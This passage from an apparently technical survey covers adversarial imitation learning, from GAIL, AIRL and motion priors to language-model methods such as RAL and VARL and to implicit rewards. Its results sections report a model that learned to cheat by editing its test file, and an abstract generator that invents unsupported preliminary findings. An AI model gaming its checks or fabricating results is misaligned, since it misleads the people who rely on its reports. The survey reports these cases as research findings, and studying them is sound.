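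Exact matching is of little use with a finite set of demonstrations, because the learner could never use a state-action pair missing from them. GAIL's penalty allows a very wide range of rewards but adapts to the data, and a neural network can generalize to unrecorded pairs.

### One round with the three answers

In the three-answer example, the demonstrator gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the learner starts with a probability of one third for each. The table compares GAIL's reward with that of another algorithm, AIRL, which uses the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D).

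| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal discriminator D | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| GAIL reward, −log(1 − D) | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Log-odds reward | 0.59 | −0.11 | −1.20 |

The discriminator's scores are enough to train the learner, although even an ideal discriminator can't reliably identify the source of a single answer. If half the answers come from the demonstrator, attributing every A to the demonstrator and every other answer to the learner is right only 63% of the time.

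With an ideal discriminator, the log-odds equal the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the learner's. Suppose the learner maximizes these log-odds as its reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from its current policy. By the formula for KL-regularized rewards, the best update multiplies each probability by (demonstrator / learner)^λ and rescales the results. At λ = 1, the learner matches the demonstrator's probabilities in one step.

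At λ = 2 it overshoots to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The next discriminator then gives C the highest reward, 1.53, because the learner produces C too rarely, and the next update returns the learner to one third for each. This is the endless cycling that Christiano warned about. The small steps that Ho and Ermon use to limit the effect of noise also prevent this cycling.

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 for every answer. The log-odds reward is then zero everywhere and GAIL's reward is 0.69 everywhere, so neither favors one answer over another. The discriminator measures resemblance to the demonstrator, so the rater's preference for B doesn't affect either reward. The discriminator's scores also change as the learner changes. If the learner always answered B, the log-odds reward for B would fall from −0.11 to −1.20, although the answer would be no worse.

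### From GANs to AIRL

GAIL takes its structure from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that with a certain kind of discriminator, GAN training is mathematically equivalent to a sampling-based version of maximum-entropy IRL.

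An ordinary discriminator has to keep adapting to the generator. But a policy can compute the probability of its own actions, so the discriminator doesn't need to learn that part. For single actions, this gives

D(s, a) = exp( f(s, a) ) / ( exp( f(s, a) ) + π(a | s) ),

where only f is learned. In the three-answer example, the ideal f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability, whatever the learner currently does, so it gives the same scores as maximum-entropy IRL. The log-odds of this discriminator are f − log π, so the changing part of the reward comes from the learner's own probabilities, and f remains when training ends.

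Finn and colleagues worked with the probabilities of whole trajectories. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this version learned poorly on all but the simplest of their benchmark tasks. Their own algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges single steps instead. They also wanted a reward they could reuse in a changed environment. GAIL's discriminator can't provide one, because it ends at 0.5 everywhere. An unrestricted f can't either, because it describes how good each action was in the original environment.

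AIRL therefore splits f into a reward g and a shaping term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb the potential shaping that demonstrations leave undetermined. Because g depends only on the current state, it cannot attach a reward to an action such as pressing a button. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant under four conditions:

- the true reward also depends only on the state;
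- each action has a certain outcome;
- the environment's states are sufficiently connected, so that chains of states with a common predecessor link all of them;
- training reaches the optimum.

The proof also assumes demonstrators who choose better actions exponentially more often, so Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies.

To test whether the reward transfers, Fu and colleagues trained AIRL on a four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3 by crawling on its hind legs, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward. The original GAIL policy, which was not retrained on the altered body, scored −58.8. That difference alone would be weak evidence, but policies retrained on AIRL rewards that could depend on actions also failed to move forward.

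Restricting the reward to states can hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On the simulated half-cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for unrestricted AIRL and 1,642.8 for GAIL. So AIRL yields a lasting reward mainly when the task is about reaching certain states, and in exchange it imitates somewhat less accurately.

### The same loop with other divergences

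GAIL's loop can minimize divergences other than Jensen–Shannon. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) gives the general form, the f-divergence:

D_f(P ‖ Q) = sum over x of Q(x) · f( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 (unrelated to the f in AIRL). Choosing f(u) = u · log u gives KL(P ‖ Q), and f(u) = −log u gives KL(Q ‖ P). Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, used this family to compare existing algorithms and added a new one, FAIRL:

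| Algorithm | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Actions in the demonstrator's situations | Forward KL |
| GAIL | Occupancy measures | Jensen–Shannon |
| AIRL | Occupancy measures | Reverse KL |
| FAIRL | Occupancy measures | Forward KL |

Ke and colleagues developed a similar view at the same time in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), but tested it only on grid worlds.

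The table suggests two reasons why adversarial methods might need fewer demonstrations than cloning. They match the situations the demonstrator visits as well as the actions, and they use more mode-seeking divergences. FAIRL was meant to separate these explanations, since it matches situations but uses the same KL direction as cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching situations accounts for most of the advantage.

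This fits the theory of compounding errors, but FAIRL may not separate the explanations as cleanly as it appears to in the table. Its reward is −ℓ · exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the log-odds, so the learner's average reward is exactly minus the forward KL. But an RL step treats the rewards as fixed. Against the uniform learner, the rewards for A, B and C are −1.06, 0.09 and 0.36, so a small step toward higher reward would move the learner away from the expert by making A rarer and C more common.

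### Rewards that depend on episode length

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) identified a bias in tasks where the episode can end early, such as when a robot falls over. GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the learner gains reward at every step it stays alive, whatever it does. With D fixed at 0.5, a 100-step episode earns 69 points and a 10-step episode earns 7. If the reward is log D, which is always negative, the same episodes earn −69 and −7, and the learner does better by ending the episode quickly. A positive reward therefore helps a robot learn to walk even if its movements don't resemble the demonstrations.

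Kostrikov and colleagues proposed an absorbing state as a remedy. When an episode ends early, the algorithm treats the remaining time as spent in this final state, which the discriminator also scores. Ending early then benefits the learner only if the demonstrator did the same.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, measured how much this matters as part of an experiment that trained more than 500,000 agents and varied over 50 design choices. The ten tasks used simulated walkers and a five-fingered robot hand. In tasks with variable episode lengths, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards, but the advantage disappeared once they added the absorbing state. Much of the learner's success had apparently come from the bias rather than from imitation.

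Ho and Ermon had expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up GAIL considerably, but Orsini and colleagues found that the overall gain was very small. The cloned policy usually deteriorated quickly because the untrained discriminator gave it poor rewards. The FAIRL reward did much worse than the others, which they attribute to the extreme values its exponential term can produce. They also found that dropout and weight decay, standard ways to prevent overfitting in supervised learning, often worked about as well as methods designed for adversarial training.

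Orsini and colleagues also compared human demonstrations with ones from RL policies on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. AIRL's log-odds reward worked best with the RL demonstrations, and GAIL's reward worked best with the human ones. With human demonstrations, it also helped to use a smaller discriminator with more protection against overfitting and to hide the demonstrators' actions from it.

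One likely reason is that the learner couldn't match the human demonstrations exactly. People sometimes paused, and they could end an episode when they considered the task done, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps. The reverse KL penalty is infinite when the learner goes where the demonstrator never goes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, so an unavoidable mismatch does less damage. Results on two tasks can't establish which reward is best for human data, but they cast doubt on tests that use only RL demonstrations, such as those by Ho and Ermon and by Fu and colleagues.

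### Adversarial motion priors

A discriminator can also supply only part of the reward. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, wanted simulated characters to carry out tasks while moving naturally. It is easy to write a reward for reaching a target but hard to write one for moving like a person. They combined a hand-written task reward with a style reward from a discriminator, which they call an adversarial motion prior (AMP):

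r = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style.

Recorded motions contain poses but not the actions that produced them, so the discriminator compares pairs of successive states. It learns to output +1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's motion. The style reward is max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²), where D is the discriminator's output. The reward is 1 for an output of +1, 0.75 for 0 and 0 for −1. Peng and colleagues weighted the task and style rewards at 0.5 each in all their experiments with a task.

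This explicitly mixes imitation and evaluation, and we can compare it with the KL dial using the three answers. If the rater's scores are the task reward and the log-odds are the style reward, training settles when all the answers earn the same total reward, because the learner then has no reason to favor any of them. At that point, each answer's probability is proportional to the demonstrator's probability times exp(λ · r), with λ = w_task / w_style. Equal weights therefore give the same policy as the dial at λ = 1.

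AMP's actual style reward can't exceed 1, however rarely the learner shows a behavior. If we halve the rater's scores so that they also lie between 0 and 1, equal weights lead to 16% A, 84% B and no C. With the log-odds instead and the same halved scores, C would keep about 5%. A bounded style reward therefore allows the task reward to eliminate a behavior that the demonstrator shows. Peng and colleagues report that AMP tends to imitate only a small part of a varied dataset, though they attribute this to a general weakness of GANs.

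In the experiments, each part of the reward limited the other. In one task, a character had to move in a given direction at speeds between 1 and 5 meters per second. With 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, it achieved 0.90 of the maximum task reward. With only walking clips, it achieved 0.46, because it never ran even when the task required it. With only running clips, it achieved 0.63.

The task reward could also lead characters to combine motions in new ways. Given separate clips of walking and punching, a character learned to walk up to a target and hit it, although no clip showed this sequence. Characters trained on the task reward alone did about as well at the tasks but moved much less naturally.

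AMP copied motions less accurately than an older method that follows a recorded motion moment by moment. When Peng and colleagues removed the task reward and used single clips, the older method had the smaller average error on 18 of 20 motions. For walking, its error was 1.8 cm and AMP's was 3.0 cm. On the front flip, AMP's character only shuffled forward to avoid falling. The episode-length bias may partly explain this, because the style reward is never negative and the character can collect more of it by staying upright.

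AMP has since become common in humanoid robot research. *DAMP* (2026) uses the same weighted sum for walking and adds a mechanism that interpolates between the task and style rewards. *RoboStriker* (2026) uses a motion discriminator to keep a boxing robot's movements human-like. Most recent changes concern the discriminator, because a single one trained on all the clips can reward a motion that is natural but wrong for the moment. *T-GMP* (2026) warns that different styles can merge into one under standard AMP, and *SkillX* (2026), on robot soccer, finds that a shared discriminator gives ambiguous guidance.

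One remedy is to train several discriminators. *SkillX* has one for each skill and blends their rewards while the robot switches between skills. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) sorts 90 clips of people dodging into four groups by direction, and it chooses the discriminator that scores the robot according to the direction in which the robot should escape. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for getting up after a fall and another for walking and running.

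The alternative is to give a single discriminator more information about the situation. *T-GMP* adds a terrain map, and *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) adds a context-dependent adapter to an ordinary AMP discriminator. Either way, the designers partly decide which demonstrations are worth copying at a given moment, a decision that the original AMP left to training.

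*ADP* (2026) instead changes what the discriminator compares, replacing joint positions and velocities with features of the robot's dynamics. As a control, it also tests a reward that uses the same features and recordings but measures the distance to typical examples directly, without a discriminator. This lets readers separate the benefit of better features from the benefit of adversarial training. The quantitative comparisons are all in simulation, and the demonstrations on a physical Unitree G1 robot are only qualitative.

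## Adversarial imitation in language models

Good examples are often easy to collect for tasks that are hard to score automatically. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for instance, publishes the abstracts of tens of thousands of funded grants, but no program can reliably tell a good abstract from a bad one. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which drove much of the recent progress in language-model reasoning, needs a program that can reliably score the model's outputs.

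SFT needs only the examples, but these rarely include the reasoning that led to them. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, while a published abstract contains only the final text. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that likelihood training would then have to work with

π(y | x) = sum over z of π(z, y | x),

where z is a chain of reasoning that ends in the answer y. There are far too many such chains to add up. Training on the bare answers avoids the sum but teaches the model to answer without reasoning. Adversarial imitation also avoids it, because the model can produce its own reasoning while a discriminator compares only the answers.

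### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) applies GAIL's loop to language models in a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). A generator writes reasoning and an answer. A judge, a separate language model, receives the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning. It outputs a single letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The generator's only reward is the probability the judge assigns to A, or zero if the answer is badly formatted. Meanwhile, the judge trains on reference answers labeled A and the generator's recent answers labeled B.

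The generator learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This RL method samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, along with the reasoning that preceded them. RAL also penalizes KL divergence from the initial model.

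If the judge becomes too accurate too early, it scores all generated answers near zero, and the generator gets little information about which ones are better. RAL therefore skips the judge's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, which was 75% in most experiments. After a set number of skipped updates, the judge trains anyway so that it keeps adapting as the generator's answers change.

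Against an ideal judge, a generator earns the highest possible average reward by copying the demonstrator exactly. With the three answers A, B and C, which the demonstrator gives with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, copying earns 0.50 on average, giving each answer a third of the time earns 0.45, and always answering B earns 0.23. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) shows that this reward corresponds to minimizing another f-divergence, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. Each reward stays between 0 and 1, which avoids the extreme values that an exponential or a logarithm can produce.

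### Three tasks with a hidden checker

Bou and colleagues first used tasks where a program can check the answers, but did not use the program in RAL's training. The generator had to multiply two four-digit numbers, solve Countdown-Code, or convert a molecule's SMILES string (a text notation for its structure) into a chemical formula. In Countdown-Code, the model writes an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and reaches a target. It can also cheat by editing the file that tests its solution.

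The generators were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters respectively. The table gives accuracy on 800 held-out problems, or average reward for Countdown-Code, where a well-formed but failing solution still earns 0.2.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Checker's reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
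| Checker's reward times judge's score | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge as large as the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge (4, 32 and 32 billion) | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

With a large enough judge, RAL did about as well as training on the checker. On multiplication, training with the larger judges nearly matched training on the checker after 2,000 steps and matched it by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, smaller judges stopped improving the generator or made it worse, while the 32-billion-parameter judge produced better results than the checker after 4,000 steps. That lead is within the margin of error, though, and Bou and colleagues deliberately trained RAL for longer than the baselines.

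A method that rewards only resemblance can produce the multiplication result because each problem has a single right answer, and the references always give it. If the generator is right with probability p, an ideal judge scores the right answer 1/(1 + p) and every wrong answer zero. At 95% accuracy, even this judge can identify an answer's source only 53% of the time, but right answers still score 0.51 and wrong ones zero. After GRPO rescales the rewards, they are the same as the checker's. On such a task, imitating the references perfectly and being correct are the same goal, so the experiment tests whether a judge can learn to recognize correctness from examples. It doesn't test tasks where an answer can resemble the references more closely without being better.

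Some of the judges' prompts also included information about what counts as correct. The multiplication prompt describes the references as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt lists what makes a solution valid. GPT-5.5 generated the Countdown-Code references, and a program removed the incorrect ones. The SMILES judge received no definition of a correct answer beyond the question itself.

The SFT models answered without reasoning, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model evidently can't multiply four-digit numbers in one step, so their 0.5% score on multiplication reflects the missing reasoning at least as much as any weakness of imitation. On SMILES, where reasoning seems to matter less, SFT beat every RL method by a wide margin.

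Bou and colleagues suggest that RAL overtook the checker on SMILES because the checker gives no signal when all answers in a group are wrong, whereas a judge can still score some wrong answers higher than others. This is plausible, but the table also shows a ten-point gap between the run that used the checker alone and the run that multiplied the checker's reward by the judge's score. The multiplied reward is also zero when all answers are wrong, and after GRPO's rescaling it should act almost like the checker alone. If this gap comes from chance variation between runs, the similar gap between RAL and the checker could as well.

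### Grant abstracts without a checker

RAL is meant for tasks such as writing NIH grant abstracts. Bou and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter generator only the title of a grant and trained it to write abstracts that resemble about 20,000 real ones, using a 235-billion-parameter judge. They added a buffer of past generations to keep the judge from forgetting how to recognize the generator's earlier outputs, and averaged the judge's weights over time to smooth the reward.

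The judges in the evaluation were five language models and people who had a biomedical PhD or were working toward one. They received a title with a real and a generated abstract, and had to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they picked the real one by mistake, which would be 50% of the time if the abstracts were impossible to tell apart.

| Generator | Model evaluators | Human evaluators |
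|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| Same model before RAL | at most 4% | 44% |
| SFT | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The improvement with model evaluators is large. The improvement with human evaluators is less certain, because the generator fooled them 44% of the time before training and 55% after, with a margin of error of nine points on the second figure. People also found the frontier models easier to spot than the untrained 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model seems unlikely to write better science, so the test probably measures resemblance to NIH abstracts more than quality.

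### Four other ways to use a judge

Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) trains a small student model to resemble a stronger teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, developed it for teachers such as GPT-5-Chat, which supply text but not their internal probabilities. A discriminator learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student, using the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models and always treating the teacher's answer as the preferred one. The student learns to maximize the discriminator's score.

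Like RAL, RARO, a method by Cai and colleagues, learns from expert answers that don't include reasoning. Its critic receives an expert answer and a generated one, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as generator and critic. The tie option matters most when the two answers are about equally good, because a critic forced to choose would guess and give the generator a random reward. The critic's reward is 1 for a correct verdict and, for example, 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure.

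In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) present R-AIRL, a method that requires the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. It trains a critic to score the reasoning and uses AIRL's log-odds as the reward. The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last one. Scoring only the last token usually produced the best models. Denser scores give more detail about where an argument goes wrong, but they made training less stable.

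VARL, the method of Damani and colleagues, keeps a correctness check and adds a reward for resembling the demonstrator. The reward is the discriminator's score if the answer passes the check and zero if it fails. Suppose the checker accepts A and B but rejects C. With an ideal discriminator and no KL penalty, the generator settles at two thirds A and one third B, which are the demonstrator's proportions among the accepted answers. VARL is therefore meant to imitate only the part of the demonstrator's behavior that passes the check. AMP instead uses a weighted sum of task and style rewards, so a high style reward can compensate for failing the task.

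The next table shows one main result for each method.

| Method | Learns from | Test | SFT | Method | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | Teacher's answers | Chat, scored by GPT-4o (14 billion) | 50.6 | 52.1 | none |
| RARO | Expert answers | DeepMath, a set of math problems (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| R-AIRL | Expert reasoning and answers | GSM8K, school math (7 billion) | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
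| VARL | Demonstrations and a checker | Countdown-Code, true accuracy (3 billion) | 20% | 60% | slightly above 60% |

The VARL comparison uses a checker the model can't tamper with. With the ordinary checker, the model trained only on the checker's reward learned to edit the test file, and it still cheated in over 96% of cases when Damani and colleagues added a KL penalty. The model trained with VARL cheated in 1% of cases, although a tenth of its demonstrations contained cheating. This is probably because cheating becomes a sign of a generated answer once the generator cheats often.

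On a bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the checker's reward did. The VARL model also kept its edits as small as those of human programmers, while the model trained on the checker alone rewrote whole programs. The SFT model made small edits but didn't reliably fix the bugs.

RARO came closer to matching training with a verifiable reward when answers were easy to check. On a version of Countdown with four numbers and a target of 24, it scored 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for training with a checker and 40.7% for SFT. On DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again, RARO trailed training with a checker by 8.7 points. For poems, which have no checker, GPT-5 picked RARO's poem over the human expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for SFT's poem.

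R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting only the best version of R-AIRL for each. An outcome checker did better than R-AIRL in all nine. The critic is also useful after training, since picking the answer with the highest critic score out of 16 beat a random pick in 26 of 27 tests.

GAD's gains were small on GPT-4o's scale, where 50 means parity with GPT-4o, but they held for all five student models and all four test sets. Human evaluators also preferred its answers to SFT's in most cases. But a simpler method may do as well. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected the student's answers once, before training, and trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to these. It matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons and ran ten times faster. For teacher imitation in chat, much of the benefit may therefore come from contrasting good answers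 with the student's own, which doesn't require a judge that keeps adapting. This may not hold for reasoning tasks. Cai and colleagues tested a similar preference method that collected new answers in each of three rounds, and it did worse than SFT on DeepMath at every model size.

### Does the judge learn style or quality?

The main objection to these methods is that a discriminator only has to identify who wrote an answer. If the references are longer or formatted differently, it can do this without measuring the answer's quality. Fanconi and colleagues raise this objection to labeling all expert text as positive and all generated text as negative, and their results support it. With these labels, a 3-billion-parameter model reached only 31% on GSM8K.

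Their first countermeasure, answer agreement, counts generated reasoning as a positive example if it reaches the same final answer as the expert, and as a negative one otherwise. Both groups then contain generated text, so the critic can't rely on style alone. Accuracy rose to 56%. The second corrupts the expert's reasoning, for instance by changing a number or flipping a plus sign, and uses the result as a negative example. This hardly changed the trained model's accuracy, but it made the critic better at choosing among finished answers. With both countermeasures, the correlation between the critic's reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and the influence of formatting fell.

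The result depends mostly on answer agreement, which on school math is a correctness check because the expert's answer is right. It therefore confirms that critics use style as a shortcut, but doesn't show that imitation can overcome this without a checker. Grant abstracts and poems have no final answer to compare, so answer agreement can't be used for them. One could still corrupt expert examples, but would have to know which changes make an abstract worse.

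Damani and colleagues observed the shortcut in story writing. When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generated stories swung up and down during training. They solved this by giving the discriminator short summaries of each story's plot, style and tone instead of whole stories. The summaries remove some shortcuts, but using them means the designers decide which features of a human story are worth copying.

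Bou and colleagues reply that the shortcuts can disappear by themselves. Suppose reference abstracts are longer than generated ones. The judge learns to reward length, and the generator writes longer abstracts until length no longer distinguishes the two. The judge then has to find another difference. On this view, adversarial training works as a curriculum, because superficial differences should run out before deep ones. This requires the judge to keep training. When Ye and colleagues froze GAD's discriminator, the student was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps.

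The argument holds only if the generator can remove each superficial difference and the judge can find the deeper ones. If the generator can't remove a superficial difference, the judge can keep relying on it, as in Christiano's example of the star that the learner can't collect. The results on judge size support the second condition, since larger judges gave rewards that tracked the size of the generator's errors more closely.

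But Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's score alone, and this didn't improve accuracy on bug fixing or Countdown-Code. Bou and colleagues got much better results on Countdown-Code, which they attribute to larger judges and longer training. Judge size can't be the whole explanation, because the generator reached 0.718 even with a judge of its own size. The judge's prompt described a valid solution, which may have helped. It may also have helped that the judge saw only the expression and whether the test file had changed, which left little style to exploit. Removing only the description from the prompt would help separate these explanations.

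The evidence is weaker for tasks without a checker. During training on grant abstracts, the judge's accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered, which is consistent with a curriculum but also with the generator finding a series of new superficial tricks. Bou and colleagues read some of the abstracts and found that later ones connected hypotheses, aims and experiments more coherently, but they did not ask experts to rate scientific merit. The poetry and chat results are better evidence of quality because the evaluators judged which text was better instead of which was real. For poetry, however, the only evaluator was a language model.

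The grant abstracts also show how resemblance and quality can conflict. Real abstracts often report preliminary findings, so the generator learned to report them too, although it had only a title to work from. One generated abstract claims that a new nanomedicine worked better in mice than the most advanced drug candidate for acute kidney injury. It fooled all five model evaluators and most of the human ones. Bou and colleagues propose giving real research results to both the generator and the judge, which would at least let the judge notice unsupported claims.

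## The reward implied by a model trained to copy

GAIL and the methods based on it train a second network to supply the reward. A policy trained only by likelihood, such as a language model after SFT, may not need one, because we can calculate a reward from the policy's own probabilities. Researchers call this an implicit reward. Maximum-entropy IRL gave such a reward in the three-answer example, where each answer's reward was the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant. A language model's response is a series of token choices, and the same idea gives a reward for each token.

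### From logits to a reward for each token

The calculation assumes that the policy maximizes reward plus entropy. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s: its immediate reward plus all the reward and entropy that follow. In each state, the policy then maximizes

sum over a of π(a | s) · ( Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) ).

This is the KL-regularized objective again, with a reference that treats all actions alike, so the best probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). If V(s), the value of the state, is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions, then

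log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

A language model turns logits into probabilities in exactly this way, so its logits can serve as action values. In text the next state s′ is certain, because it is the text so far plus the new token. Without discounting, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), and therefore

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When we sum these rewards over a response, the values in the middle cancel. With V set to zero at the end, the total is the log-probability of the response plus the value of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt.

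Suppose answer A is a single token, while B and C share a first token and differ in the second. A perfect copy of the demonstrator gives the shared token a probability of 0.4, then continues to B with probability 0.75 and to C with probability 0.25. Adding 5 to both logits for the second token changes no probability, but it raises V after the first token by 5. The first token's reward then falls by 5 and the second token's rises by 5, so the total is unchanged. Likelihood training therefore determines how the rewards of whole responses compare, but not how each reward divides among the tokens. This shift is an example of potential shaping, which makes rewards ambiguous in IRL generally.

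### SFT as inverse Q-learning

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) introduced the method of learning a reward through Q in *IQ-Learn*. IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) learns only Q and derives both the reward and the policy from it, whereas adversarial imitation alternates between learning the two. Training is more stable because it maximizes one concave objective instead of optimizing two functions against each other. On Atari games, Garg and colleagues report three to seven times the performance of earlier methods with a third of the practice. The inferred rewards also correlated strongly with the true ones.

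Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, the one with no discounting and no penalty on the reward. In this case, IQ-Learn maximizes the average over the demonstrations of

sum over t of ( Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) ) − V(s_0).

Adding and subtracting V(s_t) in each term turns the sum into the sum of Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t), plus V(s_0), minus the value at the end. The value at the end is zero and V(s_0) cancels, which leaves the sum of log π(a_t | s_t), the SFT objective.

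*Beyond Imitation* concludes that SFT learns a reward as well as a policy. But one can also take the equivalence to mean that inverse Q-learning on text is just cloning when there is no penalty on the reward. This reading fits *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024), which rewrites inverse Q-learning as likelihood training plus a regularizer that links the values of successive steps. *Beyond Imitation* also proves that an accurate policy implies an accurate reward, but the proof requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which SFT lacks.

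### Dense-Path REINFORCE

If SFT has learned a reward, RL can try to maximize it. The log-probability alone is a poor choice because it is never positive. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token answer scores −69 and a 10-token answer scores −7, so training favors short answers. *Beyond Imitation* therefore subtracts a baseline:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s),

where π_half is the model saved halfway through SFT. A token earns a positive reward if the second half of SFT made it more likely. The algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, samples responses from the model and adjusts each token's probability according to the sum of the rewards from that token to the end.

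The experiments used 100,000 demonstrations and four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. SFT and RL used the same prompts. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of its SFT version. The table gives the range of win rates across the four models and three sets of test prompts. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over SFT.

| Reward | Win rate against SFT |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the halfway model, at every token | 55–67% |
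| The same log-ratio, added up and given at the end | 47–66% |
| Log-probability without a baseline | 40–51% |

Keeping the V terms in the reward lowered win rates by 2 to 9 points compared with the full method, as expected if SFT leaves the level of V undetermined.

The gains over SFT are consistent, but the equivalence theorem only partly explains them. The theorem supports using the log-probability as a reward, but that reward did no better than SFT. The improvement depends on the baseline, which the theorem doesn't supply. The paper proves that gains on the baseline-relative reward carry over to the true reward, minus 2H times the largest error at any token, where H is the response length in tokens. For a 500-token response and a largest error of 0.1, the amount subtracted is 100, so the guarantee is weak for long texts.

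### The endogenous reward

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the same conversion to any language model trained to predict the next token, even one without fine-tuning. They call the result the endogenous reward. It is higher for responses to which the model assigns high probability, and so for responses that are common in its training data.

Whether common responses are also good depends on who wrote the training text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the assumptions behind the result. Many people who wrote web pages were not trying to give the best answer to a question. More precisely, the theory assumes, as maximum-entropy IRL does, that better choices are exponentially more likely. The demonstrator in the three-answer example violates this assumption.

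*Generalist Reward Models* tests the reward on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is better. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the endogenous reward picked the better response 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. It did well on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%), but was barely better than chance on math (56.7%) and code (53.2%). This Qwen model is instruction-tuned, so its later training used selected answers. The test therefore can't show how good a reward ordinary web text would provide.

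The endogenous reward changes with the prompt. With a system prompt for entertainment, it ranked 72% of entertainment pairs correctly but only 30% of academic ones. With a prompt for academic work, it ranked 77% of the academic pairs correctly.

### DPO's implicit reward

An implicit reward can also come from preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, ref(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z, and solves for the reward:

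r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x), with β = 1/λ.

The Z term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO puts the remaining log-ratio into the usual loss for reward models and trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

For the three answers and β = 1, the best policy has probabilities of 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. Dividing each by the demonstrator's probability and taking the logarithm gives −0.37, 0.63 and −1.37. Adding 1.37 to each gives the rater's scores of 1, 2 and 0. The implicit reward reflects the rater's preference for B because the policy learned from the rater.

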